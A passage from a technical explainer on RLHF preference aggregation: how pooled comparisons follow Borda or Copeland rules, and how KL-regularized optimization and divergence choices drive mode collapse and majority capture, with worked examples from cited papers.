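A percentile measures how many alternatives a response beats for a given person, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where ignoring the margin changes which response wins. In their example, 60% of people value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response Y is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But X's Borda score is 0.57 and Y's is 0.60, so Y gets the highest reward.

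With only two responses, Borda's rule becomes majority rule, and strength of feeling can count for even less. Shirali and colleagues imagine a response that 90% of people like slightly better than the alternative, by half a unit of reward, and that the other 10% find offensive, at 10.5 units worse. The alternative has the higher average reward, but the offensive response has the higher Borda score, 0.53 to 0.47.

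Ordinary comparisons don't contain enough information for any algorithm to reliably compute average utility. Suppose response P is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response Q is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, Q is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between P and Q, so their comparison data are identical, but Q has the higher average in the first and P has the higher average in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average utility from such comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for people whose choices are noisy, provided that the data don't record who made each choice.

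One sufficient condition for the two rankings to agree is that people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This is plausible when the disagreement is mostly random error, but much less plausible when some responses divide people and others don't, which is the case of most interest here. The average is also not always the better standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it could give great power to the people with the most extreme preferences, and Borda's rule limits that power.

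### The alternatives that people compare

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, Pew asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali's team divided the respondents into Republicans and Republican leaners (45%), Democrats and Democratic leaners (48%), and people who leaned neither way or refused to say (7%). They then inferred each group's reward for each answer from how often its members chose that answer.

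When every answer was equally likely to appear as the alternative, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only each group's second or third choice. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely", which was the Republicans' first choice and the unaffiliated group's second. The researchers then changed how often each answer appeared as the alternative, moving a fifth of the probability from some answers to others. This changed the Borda winner but not the average rewards, which don't depend on the alternatives.

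The example shows that real differences of opinion can produce the effect, but it is limited evidence about language models. People were reporting their own plans, not judging responses, and the rewards come from a formula that converts choice shares into utilities. Shirali and colleagues also chose the question because its Borda and average-reward rankings differ. The two rankings agreed for most of the survey questions they examined, possibly because the groups gave similar answers.

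In preference training, the alternatives are usually responses sampled from a model, and they often include the same answer in several wordings. These near-duplicates can change the scores. In the colour example, suppose the model also produces navy, and everyone ranks it just below blue. Blue beats navy in all five rankings and red beats it in only two, so blue now has 11 wins and red has 9. Blue therefore gets the highest reward instead of red, although nobody ranks navy first and it adds almost nothing to the choices.

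Halpern and colleagues describe a property that this pooling lacks. Adding a near-copy of a response should give the two nearly the same reward and leave the rewards of unrelated responses almost unchanged. They point out that the number of copies often depends as much on how the candidates were sampled and filtered as on what people want. Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to detect. So the modes of the model that writes the candidates affect the scores before the policy starts to optimize them. If that model writes one kind of answer very often, a response's reward depends mainly on how it compares with that kind.

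### Majority-vote labels

Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent pipelines collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the original colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest reward.

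Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when each pair is labelled with the majority's choice, a response gets the highest reward if more than half the people rank it first or if it is a Condorcet winner. However, the labels no longer show how large each majority was, since a split of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a split of 99 to 1. When 60% of people prefer blue to red, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair alone is 0.41 if the model is trained on every vote. If it is trained only on the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Majority labels can therefore put the majority's favourite ahead of a compromise response, but they also remove the evidence that would have kept its lead small.

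### One judge per pair

To explain why ordinary RLHF works well despite failing so many of the standards in voting theory, Xiao and colleagues also argue that it already respects majorities in practice. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, since a second judge would double the cost. Different people may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. They then prove that if one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

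Each pair has a single label, which is automatically unanimous, so the mathematics is the same as for majority-vote labels. But the "majority" in the theorem is then one person, and chance determines whether that person's choice matches the majority of the population.

In the colour example, the result depends on who happens to judge each pair. Suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs. Red always beats green and beats blue with probability 40%, so red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the rewards are equal. The theorem holds in every case, yet blue, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than red. If one randomly chosen person instead ranks all three colours, as the InstructGPT contractors ranked all the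 responses to a prompt, blue comes first 60% of the time and red 40%.

A reward model must also generalize across prompts. Suppose it is trained on many prompts that ask essentially the same question, each labeled by different people. If it treats the prompts alike, their labels combine like repeated judgments of one prompt. Red again wins 70% of its comparisons and blue 60%, so red gets the highest reward. Using one judge per pair therefore preserves the majority's preference only to the extent that judges mostly agree or that people compare only two kinds of response.

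The assumption also fails for datasets with several judges per comparison, such as MultiPref, unless developers first reduce the judgments to one label. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the good behaviour is "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling. They recommend majority-vote labels where developers can afford more judges.

### How much satisfaction the pooling can cost

The examples so far show that the pooled score can pick a response other than the one with the highest average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s\,(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $s$ sets how reliably people choose what they like better. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty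 weight.) The distortion of a training method is

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 3 means that for some population it achieves only a third of that.

Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic function is curved. With $s=5$, a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 chooses the better response 62% of the time, 12 points above chance. A person whose utilities differ by 1 does so 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the vote share only four times as far. When choices are noisier, the relevant part of the curve is nearly straight, so vote shares track average utility more closely. More reliable judges can therefore make the worst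 case worse, because it is harder to infer from their votes how strongly they feel.

Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for unlimited data and large $s$. They compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning, which optimizes win rates directly instead of fitting a score.

| Method | Policy free to move any distance from the reference model | Distance limited by a cap on the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
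| RLHF and DPO | at least about $s$, at most on the order of $s^2$ | at least exponential in $s$, or unlimited |
| Nash learning | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about $s/2$ | at least about $s/2$ |

The exact lower bound on distortion for any method is $\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$. At $s=5$ this is about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable average utility. The unlimited distortion of RLHF and DPO arises when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, instead of both being drawn independently from the same distribution.

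These figures describe the least favourable population, so they don't predict the loss in a typical training run. If most real disagreements resemble the Pew questions on which the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed, the usual loss is much smaller. The bounds still rule out a general guarantee that fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons will leave people nearly as satisfied, on average, as they could be.

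## How optimization turns a small lead into near-certainty

In the colour example, red's pooled reward is only about 0.31 higher than blue's, which corresponds to a 58% chance of beating blue in a comparison. If the reference model gives the three colours equally often and training maximizes the RLHF objective exactly, with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the policy answers red about 96% of the time. This jump follows from the objective's exact solution and doesn't require a flaw in the optimizer.

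### The regularized optimum

For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence in the RLHF objective puts the reward and the penalty inside one average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

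$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, the regularized optimum, is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

RLHF therefore involves two reverse KL divergences. The penalty is the divergence from the reference model, while maximizing the whole objective minimizes the divergence from $\pi^*$. GX-Chen and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradients also match, up to a factor of β, so following the exact gradient of the RLHF objective reduces the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the identity also holds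 for models that cannot reach $\pi^*$, so the best policy such a model can represent is the one with the lowest reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

A perfectly trained policy is only as varied as $\pi^*$. Take the model that writes short summaries 50% of the time, medium ones 30% and long ones 20%, and suppose judges slightly prefer longer ones. The rewards are 0 for short, 0.1 for medium and 0.2 for long, so a judge would choose a long summary over a short one 55% of the time.

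| Penalty weight β | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001% | 0.007% | 99.993% |

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten and β by ten leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

### The odds between two responses

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z$, which would be impossible to compute for real text. What remains is the odds formula:

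$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two responses equally often, the first term on the right is zero, leaving only the reward-gap term. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The higher-scoring response is then $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would choose the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time with a gap of 0.1.

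At this β, the lower-scoring response keeps at least a tenth of the leader's probability only if the score gap is below 0.0023, which corresponds to judges splitting 50.06 to 49.94. A reward model is unlikely to be that accurate, so when two responses are equally good, errors in the fitted scores would probably decide which one the optimized model produces.

A larger β can also make poor outputs more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a simple policy that chooses among 100 outputs. The policy collapsed onto the output with the highest reward when the penalty was weak. A strong penalty made it cover more of the good outputs, but it also gave the poor ones more often.

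If two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the reference model's odds persist at every β. This is usually the case in RLVR, where all correct answers earn the same reward. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. Lowering β shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones but doesn't change the odds among the correct ones. Similarly, if judges split evenly between two opinions that the reference model gives at odds of 15 to 1, the optimum gives the one the reference model favors 94% of the time.

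When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two terms can pull in opposite directions. They cancel at a critical value of β:

$$\beta_{\text{crit}}=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two responses to the same prompt. The one that is more common under the reference model has a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one has a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1. After optimization, the two are equally likely at the critical β of 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward response is still 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward one. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward response is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. The probabilities are similar only near the critical β, which depends on the pair, so a single β for a whole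 training run cannot balance every pair on every prompt.

These formulas compare single responses, but a mode contains a huge number of wordings. Adding up the wordings in a mode $M$ gives its total probability:

$$\pi^*(M)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y\in M\big]$$

If every wording in a mode has the same reward, the odds formula applies to the mode as it would to a single response. If the rewards vary, a small β makes the average depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring wordings. A mode can then become the more likely one because of a few very high-scoring wordings, even if its typical wording scores lower than the other mode's.

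### What happens to a split population

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the optimum to people who disagree. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the odds formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

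Training raises the odds in the population to the power of 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer $y$, the population's odds are 4 to 1. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the policy's odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so it gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. Other splits work out as follows:

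| Share of people who prefer $y$ | Policy gives $y$ at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With two responses, the exact optimum is majority capture for all but the closest splits. With three or more, the response with the highest pooled score benefits, and it may not be the majority's favourite, as red's win over blue shows.

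The same arithmetic applies to choices that nobody cares much about. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, where people may have no strong preference but the optimal policy can still use one nearly all the time. They also imagine a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would try them about once in 59 attempts.

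Whether this is a defect depends on why people disagree. If everyone would choose the same response on reflection and the 20% are mistakes, 99.9999% is a better result than 80%. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, much of it thought to be random noise. In that case, magnifying the lead removes errors, as a majority vote would. But optimization magnifies the lead just as much when the 20% have a lasting preference for something else.

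A β of 1 would reproduce the population's split, given a neutral reference model. But raising β does two things at once, as Slocum and colleagues show by splitting the penalty into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part rewards the policy's entropy. The second penalizes its cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is higher when the policy gives responses that the reference model rarely gives. Since β multiplies both, raising it to preserve variety also pushes the policy more strongly towards responses that the reference model gives often.

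### The reference model's own leanings

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51 to 49 split in those preferences leads to a policy that always gives the majority's response. With the penalty, the policy matches the population only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, which is rarely the case.

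Suppose β is 1 and 70% of people prefer tea to coffee. If the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, the trained policy suggests tea only 21% of the time, even though most people prefer it. If the reference model instead suggests tea nine times as often as coffee, the trained policy suggests tea 95% of the time, well above the 70% of people who prefer it. More accurate preference data would change neither result, because the reward is already correct.

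Lowering β magnifies the reward gap but leaves the weight on the reference model's odds unchanged. At β = 0.1, the 70/30 preference for tea outweighs a reference model that favours coffee 9 to 1, and the policy suggests tea at odds of about 530 to 1. A weak penalty therefore replaces the reference model's bias with an exaggerated version of the population's preference. The policy would still favour coffee only if the reference model favoured it much more strongly.

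Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They prove that it occurs when the reference model gives one response in a pair essentially no probability, because zero multiplied by the reward factor is still zero. To see how common such pairs are, they sampled two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. Both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B usually gave the first response a share close to 0 or 1. The reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more even.

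They suspect differences in length are part of the reason, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. If one response has 100 more tokens than another, and the model gives each extra token a probability of one half, the longer one is about $10^{30}$ times less likely. At β = 0.1, it would need a reward about 7 higher to become equally likely.

This measurement probably overstates how often whole modes disappear. It compares two exact strings, and a long answer can have far more wordings than a short one, so each wording may be very unlikely even if long answers as a group remain common. The near-zero shares show that the reference model gives individual texts very different probabilities, but measuring its bias between two opinions would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways to express each.

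Stopping training early can reduce the distortion by leaving the policy short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept this but argue that early stopping cannot remove the bias, because training still moves the policy towards the wrong target.

### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Some researchers hold that the penalty protects variety. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. In an appendix, they derive the optimum under these two terms and conclude that the regularization guarantees full support and "thus prevents mode collapse". Full support means every response the initial model could give still has a probability above zero.

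The guarantee of full support is correct, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, but it sets no useful minimum probability. A model can therefore have full support and still collapse in the sense that matters to users. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, the minority's response has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who asked 100 times a day would wait nearly 29 years, on average, to see it. At β = 0.01, the probability is about $10^{-60}$. Full support doesn't require a penalty either, since a standard language model gives every possible next token some probability.

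Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a more qualified defence. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between points in a network, with a reward of 1 for any valid path, and counted the different correct paths in 100 samples. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, and the variety of its paths kept falling until it gave only one for each pair of points. As variety fell, accuracy on new pairs began to fall too. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but made more mistakes on the training problems, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

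Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves variety if the initial model is reasonably capable. If that model rarely takes a valid step, the penalty keeps the step from disappearing but also from becoming common. This fits seemingly contradictory reports that the penalty helps some models and holds others back.

This task differs from preference training because all valid paths earn the same reward. Optimization therefore has no lead to magnify, and the penalty only has to maintain the initial model's odds. In preference training, however, human comparisons almost always produce some difference in reward. A penalty weak enough for the policy to learn much from a reward gap of 1 is also too weak to preserve the probability of a response that trails by that much.

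Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty itself, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. The formulas support the narrower claim that the penalty, at its usual strength, hardly slows the concentration, and that one coefficient controls both the spread of the policy and how close it stays to the reference model. Removing the penalty would reduce variety further, because a 51/49 split would then give 100% of the probability to the majority option.

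### When training collapses further than the optimum

Some policies end up less varied than the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format, and anything else earned 0. Because the two rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the initial model's odds between the numbers. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended with a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which was already the more likely answer under the initial model.

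Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such losses to the part of the objective that averages the reward. They study a policy with a separately adjustable score for each outcome, trained by following the exact gradient of the average reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Then

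$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

The push on an outcome is its advantage multiplied by how often the policy already produces it. Suppose the model answers 1 in 60% of cases, answers 2 in 20% and makes a formatting error in the rest. Either number earns a reward of 1 and an error earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both numbers have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.12 for 1 and 0.04 for 2, so the lead of 1 over 2 grows even though both earn the same reward, and 1 then receives a still larger share of the push.

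A common answer can even extend its lead over a better one for a while. If an answer with a reward of 0.9 appears 90% of the time, one with a reward of 1 appears 5% of the time, and one with a reward of 0 appears the remaining 5%, the pushes on the first two are 0.036 and 0.007.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected return, even when rewards are equal, but their equation gives a weaker result in that case. As incorrect answers disappear, every remaining answer earns the average reward, so the advantages approach zero and the drift slows. If all outcomes earned the same reward from the start, there would be no drift.

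Chance can still reduce variety at that stage. Wang and colleagues prove that once their model gives only valid steps, training without a penalty never makes its choices more even on average. Each update strengthens the path the model just sampled. These updates cancel out on average, but when the model happens to sample one path several times in a row, the distribution becomes less even.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the full RLHF objective. With the KL penalty, the pushes balance at the regularized optimum, where every response keeps some probability, so total collapse is no longer inevitable. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning, but it is weak when β is small. With β at 0.001, doubling the odds of answering 1 over 2 puts 1 at a disadvantage of only 0.0007 after the penalty, compared with a difference of 1 between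 a valid answer and an error. Random variation between batches of samples could easily hide such a small correction, which may be why nearly all the runs in the number task collapsed.

Dymetman identifies another cause, which arises when the model cannot represent the optimum. He considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the initial model with its invalid outputs removed, so it can remain as varied as that model's valid answers. But when two policies both fall short of the optimum, the objective ranks them by

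$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\big[\text{validity of }\pi'-\text{validity of }\pi\big]-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where validity is the share of outputs that are valid. When β is small, a tiny gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. A language model can reach almost perfect validity by memorizing one valid answer, whereas producing all of them in the right proportions requires it to coordinate its choices at every token.

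Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first and last digits match. The policy chooses each digit from the previous one alone, so it can't use the first digit when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it generates 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, because copying the previous digit always gives a valid sequence. At β = 0.1, it generates 000 in 97% of cases. The ideal target gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which the policy rarely generates.

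The same limited policy can stay much closer to that target, but the version that does so by minimizing forward KL to it produces valid sequences only about 39% of the time. A model this restricted has to collapse to be accurate, and many users would accept that. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a guarantee, because it depends on how hard it is for real models to spread probability over valid answers.

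Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse, even in this small example. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that uses both previous digits and can therefore match the target. With exact gradients and a small β, the policy still collapsed when training started from the initial model, because the rapid early increase in validity concentrated it on a single answer. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, even though the model and objective were the same, so the final variety depended on the path training took.

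## What changes when the penalty uses another divergence

The reverse-KL penalty in RLHF barely penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy produces, whereas the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, penalizes it heavily. Several research groups have therefore tried a forward-KL penalty, or something close to it, to prevent mode collapse. This slows the collapse but doesn't spread probability proportionally across modes, and much of the gain in recent experiments comes from other changes the researchers made at the same time.

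### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

For a single prompt, the new objective is the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The only part of the penalty that depends on the policy is $-\beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$. Adding a constant $\Lambda$ to enforce that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the slope for each response to zero, gives

$$r(y)+\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\Lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},\qquad \Lambda>\max_y r(y)$$

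GX-Chen and colleagues derive this optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and show that exactly one value of $\Lambda$ works for each β. The reward now sits in a denominator instead of an exponent. The difference is easy to see with the model that writes short, medium and long summaries 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, for rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2:

| Penalty weight β | Reverse-KL penalty (short / medium / long) | Forward-KL penalty (short / medium / long) |
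|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% / 31% / 23% | 46% / 31% / 23% |
| 0.1 | 18% / 29% / 53% | 21% / 22% / 57% |
| 0.05 | 4% / 16% / 80% | 12% / 13% / 75% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001% / 0.007% / 99.993% | 2.5% / 2.9% / 94.6% |

The forward penalty can concentrate probability more than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.1, it gives the leader a slightly larger share. The two penalties differ most in how quickly the other responses lose probability as β decreases. Under the forward penalty, when β is small, a response that trails the leader by a reward gap $\Delta$ keeps a probability of about $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\Delta$, so halving β only halves it. Under the reverse penalty, the same response's probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, and halving β squares that factor.

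Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the reference model gives both equally often, and β is 0.1. The minority's response then appears 3.5% of the time, compared with about one time in a million under the reverse penalty. This is still majority capture, since 20% of people prefer that response, but the minority's view remains visible. At β = 0.01, the minority's response appears about 0.4% of the time.

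If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a reverse penalty with β = 1 reproduces any split between them. No single β does this under the forward penalty, where reproducing an 80/20 split requires β = 0.74 and a 60/40 split requires β = 0.97.

Bad responses also decline slowly under the forward penalty. If 5% of the reference model's responses are harmful and score 1 point below all the others, then at β = 0.1 the forward penalty leaves about one harmful response in 220, while the reverse penalty leaves about one in 420,000.

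A forward penalty has another drawback. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum can put probability on text that the reference model would practically never write, if that text has a higher reward than any other. If a strange piece of text scores 0.5 above everything the reference model normally writes, and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 80% of the time. With a reverse penalty and a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, it would essentially never appear. A forward penalty is therefore much worse at keeping the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable.

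### Why the result is not a forward-KL fit

It is tempting to think that a forward-KL penalty turns RLHF into something like supervised fine-tuning, which covers every mode if the model is flexible enough. The gradient shows why it doesn't. Training on the penalized objective moves the policy along

$$\sum_y \Big[\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-c\big)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

where $c$ can be any constant, because $\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=0$. A forward-KL fit to a fixed target $h$ would move it along $\sum_y h(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. For the two to agree, the bracket would have to play the part of $h$. But the bracket contains $\pi$, so the supposed target changes every time the policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target works, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward.

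The first term in the bracket is the ordinary push toward higher reward. It still favours responses that the policy already gives often, so the feedback loop behind many collapses remains. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own responses, with weight β. Fitting the policy to the regularized optimum with forward KL would instead require samples from that optimum, which are impractical to draw directly. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of many sampled responses is a rough substitute.

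In RLVR, where all correct answers earn the same reward, the forward-KL optimum keeps them in the reference model's proportions, just as the reverse-KL optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two groups of good outputs, one of them rare under the reference model. The trained policy heavily favoured the common group at every β with either penalty. So if a forward-KL penalty improves variety in RLVR, it can't be because its optimum treats correct answers more evenly. A more likely reason is that training stays closer to the optimum, because samples from the reference model still include answers that the policy has stopped producing.

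### DPO with other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, brought other divergences to DPO. They considered the family of f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big],\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Both KL divergences belong to it. Wang and colleagues prove that DPO's way of writing the reward in terms of the policy also works for many other f-divergences, with $r(y)=\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant that cancels as before. The condition is that $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero, which rules out total variation and chi-squared. Their method, f-DPO, keeps the DPO loss and replaces $\log u$:

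| Divergence | Term that replaces $\log u$ |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | $\log u$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ |
| α-divergence, α between 0 and 1 | $(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ |

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The α-divergences range from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL at α = 1.

These terms lead to very different policies. To express a 73% preference at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has to multiply the odds between the two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With forward KL, it is enough to cut the rejected response's probability to one eleventh of its reference value. Raising the preferred response's probability hardly helps, because $-1/u$ can only rise from −1 to 0.

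In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon in between. They then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF comparisons and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt:

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
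| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL increased variety but greatly reduced accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, as in the DPO code that Wang and colleagues built on, guessing would score 50%. Jensen-Shannon lost almost no accuracy but gained almost no variety. Raising β in ordinary DPO would also increase variety and lower accuracy. The table has only one result per divergence, so it doesn't show whether forward KL or ordinary DPO keeps more variety at the same accuracy.

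Xiao and colleagues proved that no f-divergence penalty removes the bias towards the reference model, so none of these penalties can make a policy match the population in general. For example, if half the people prefer tea and half prefer coffee, the two rewards are equal, and every policy that chooses between them earns the same average reward. The optimal policy is therefore the one with the smallest penalty, which is a copy of the reference model. If the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, the optimal policy does too, for any f-divergence and any β.

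### Multi-attempt accuracy in SQL and mathematics

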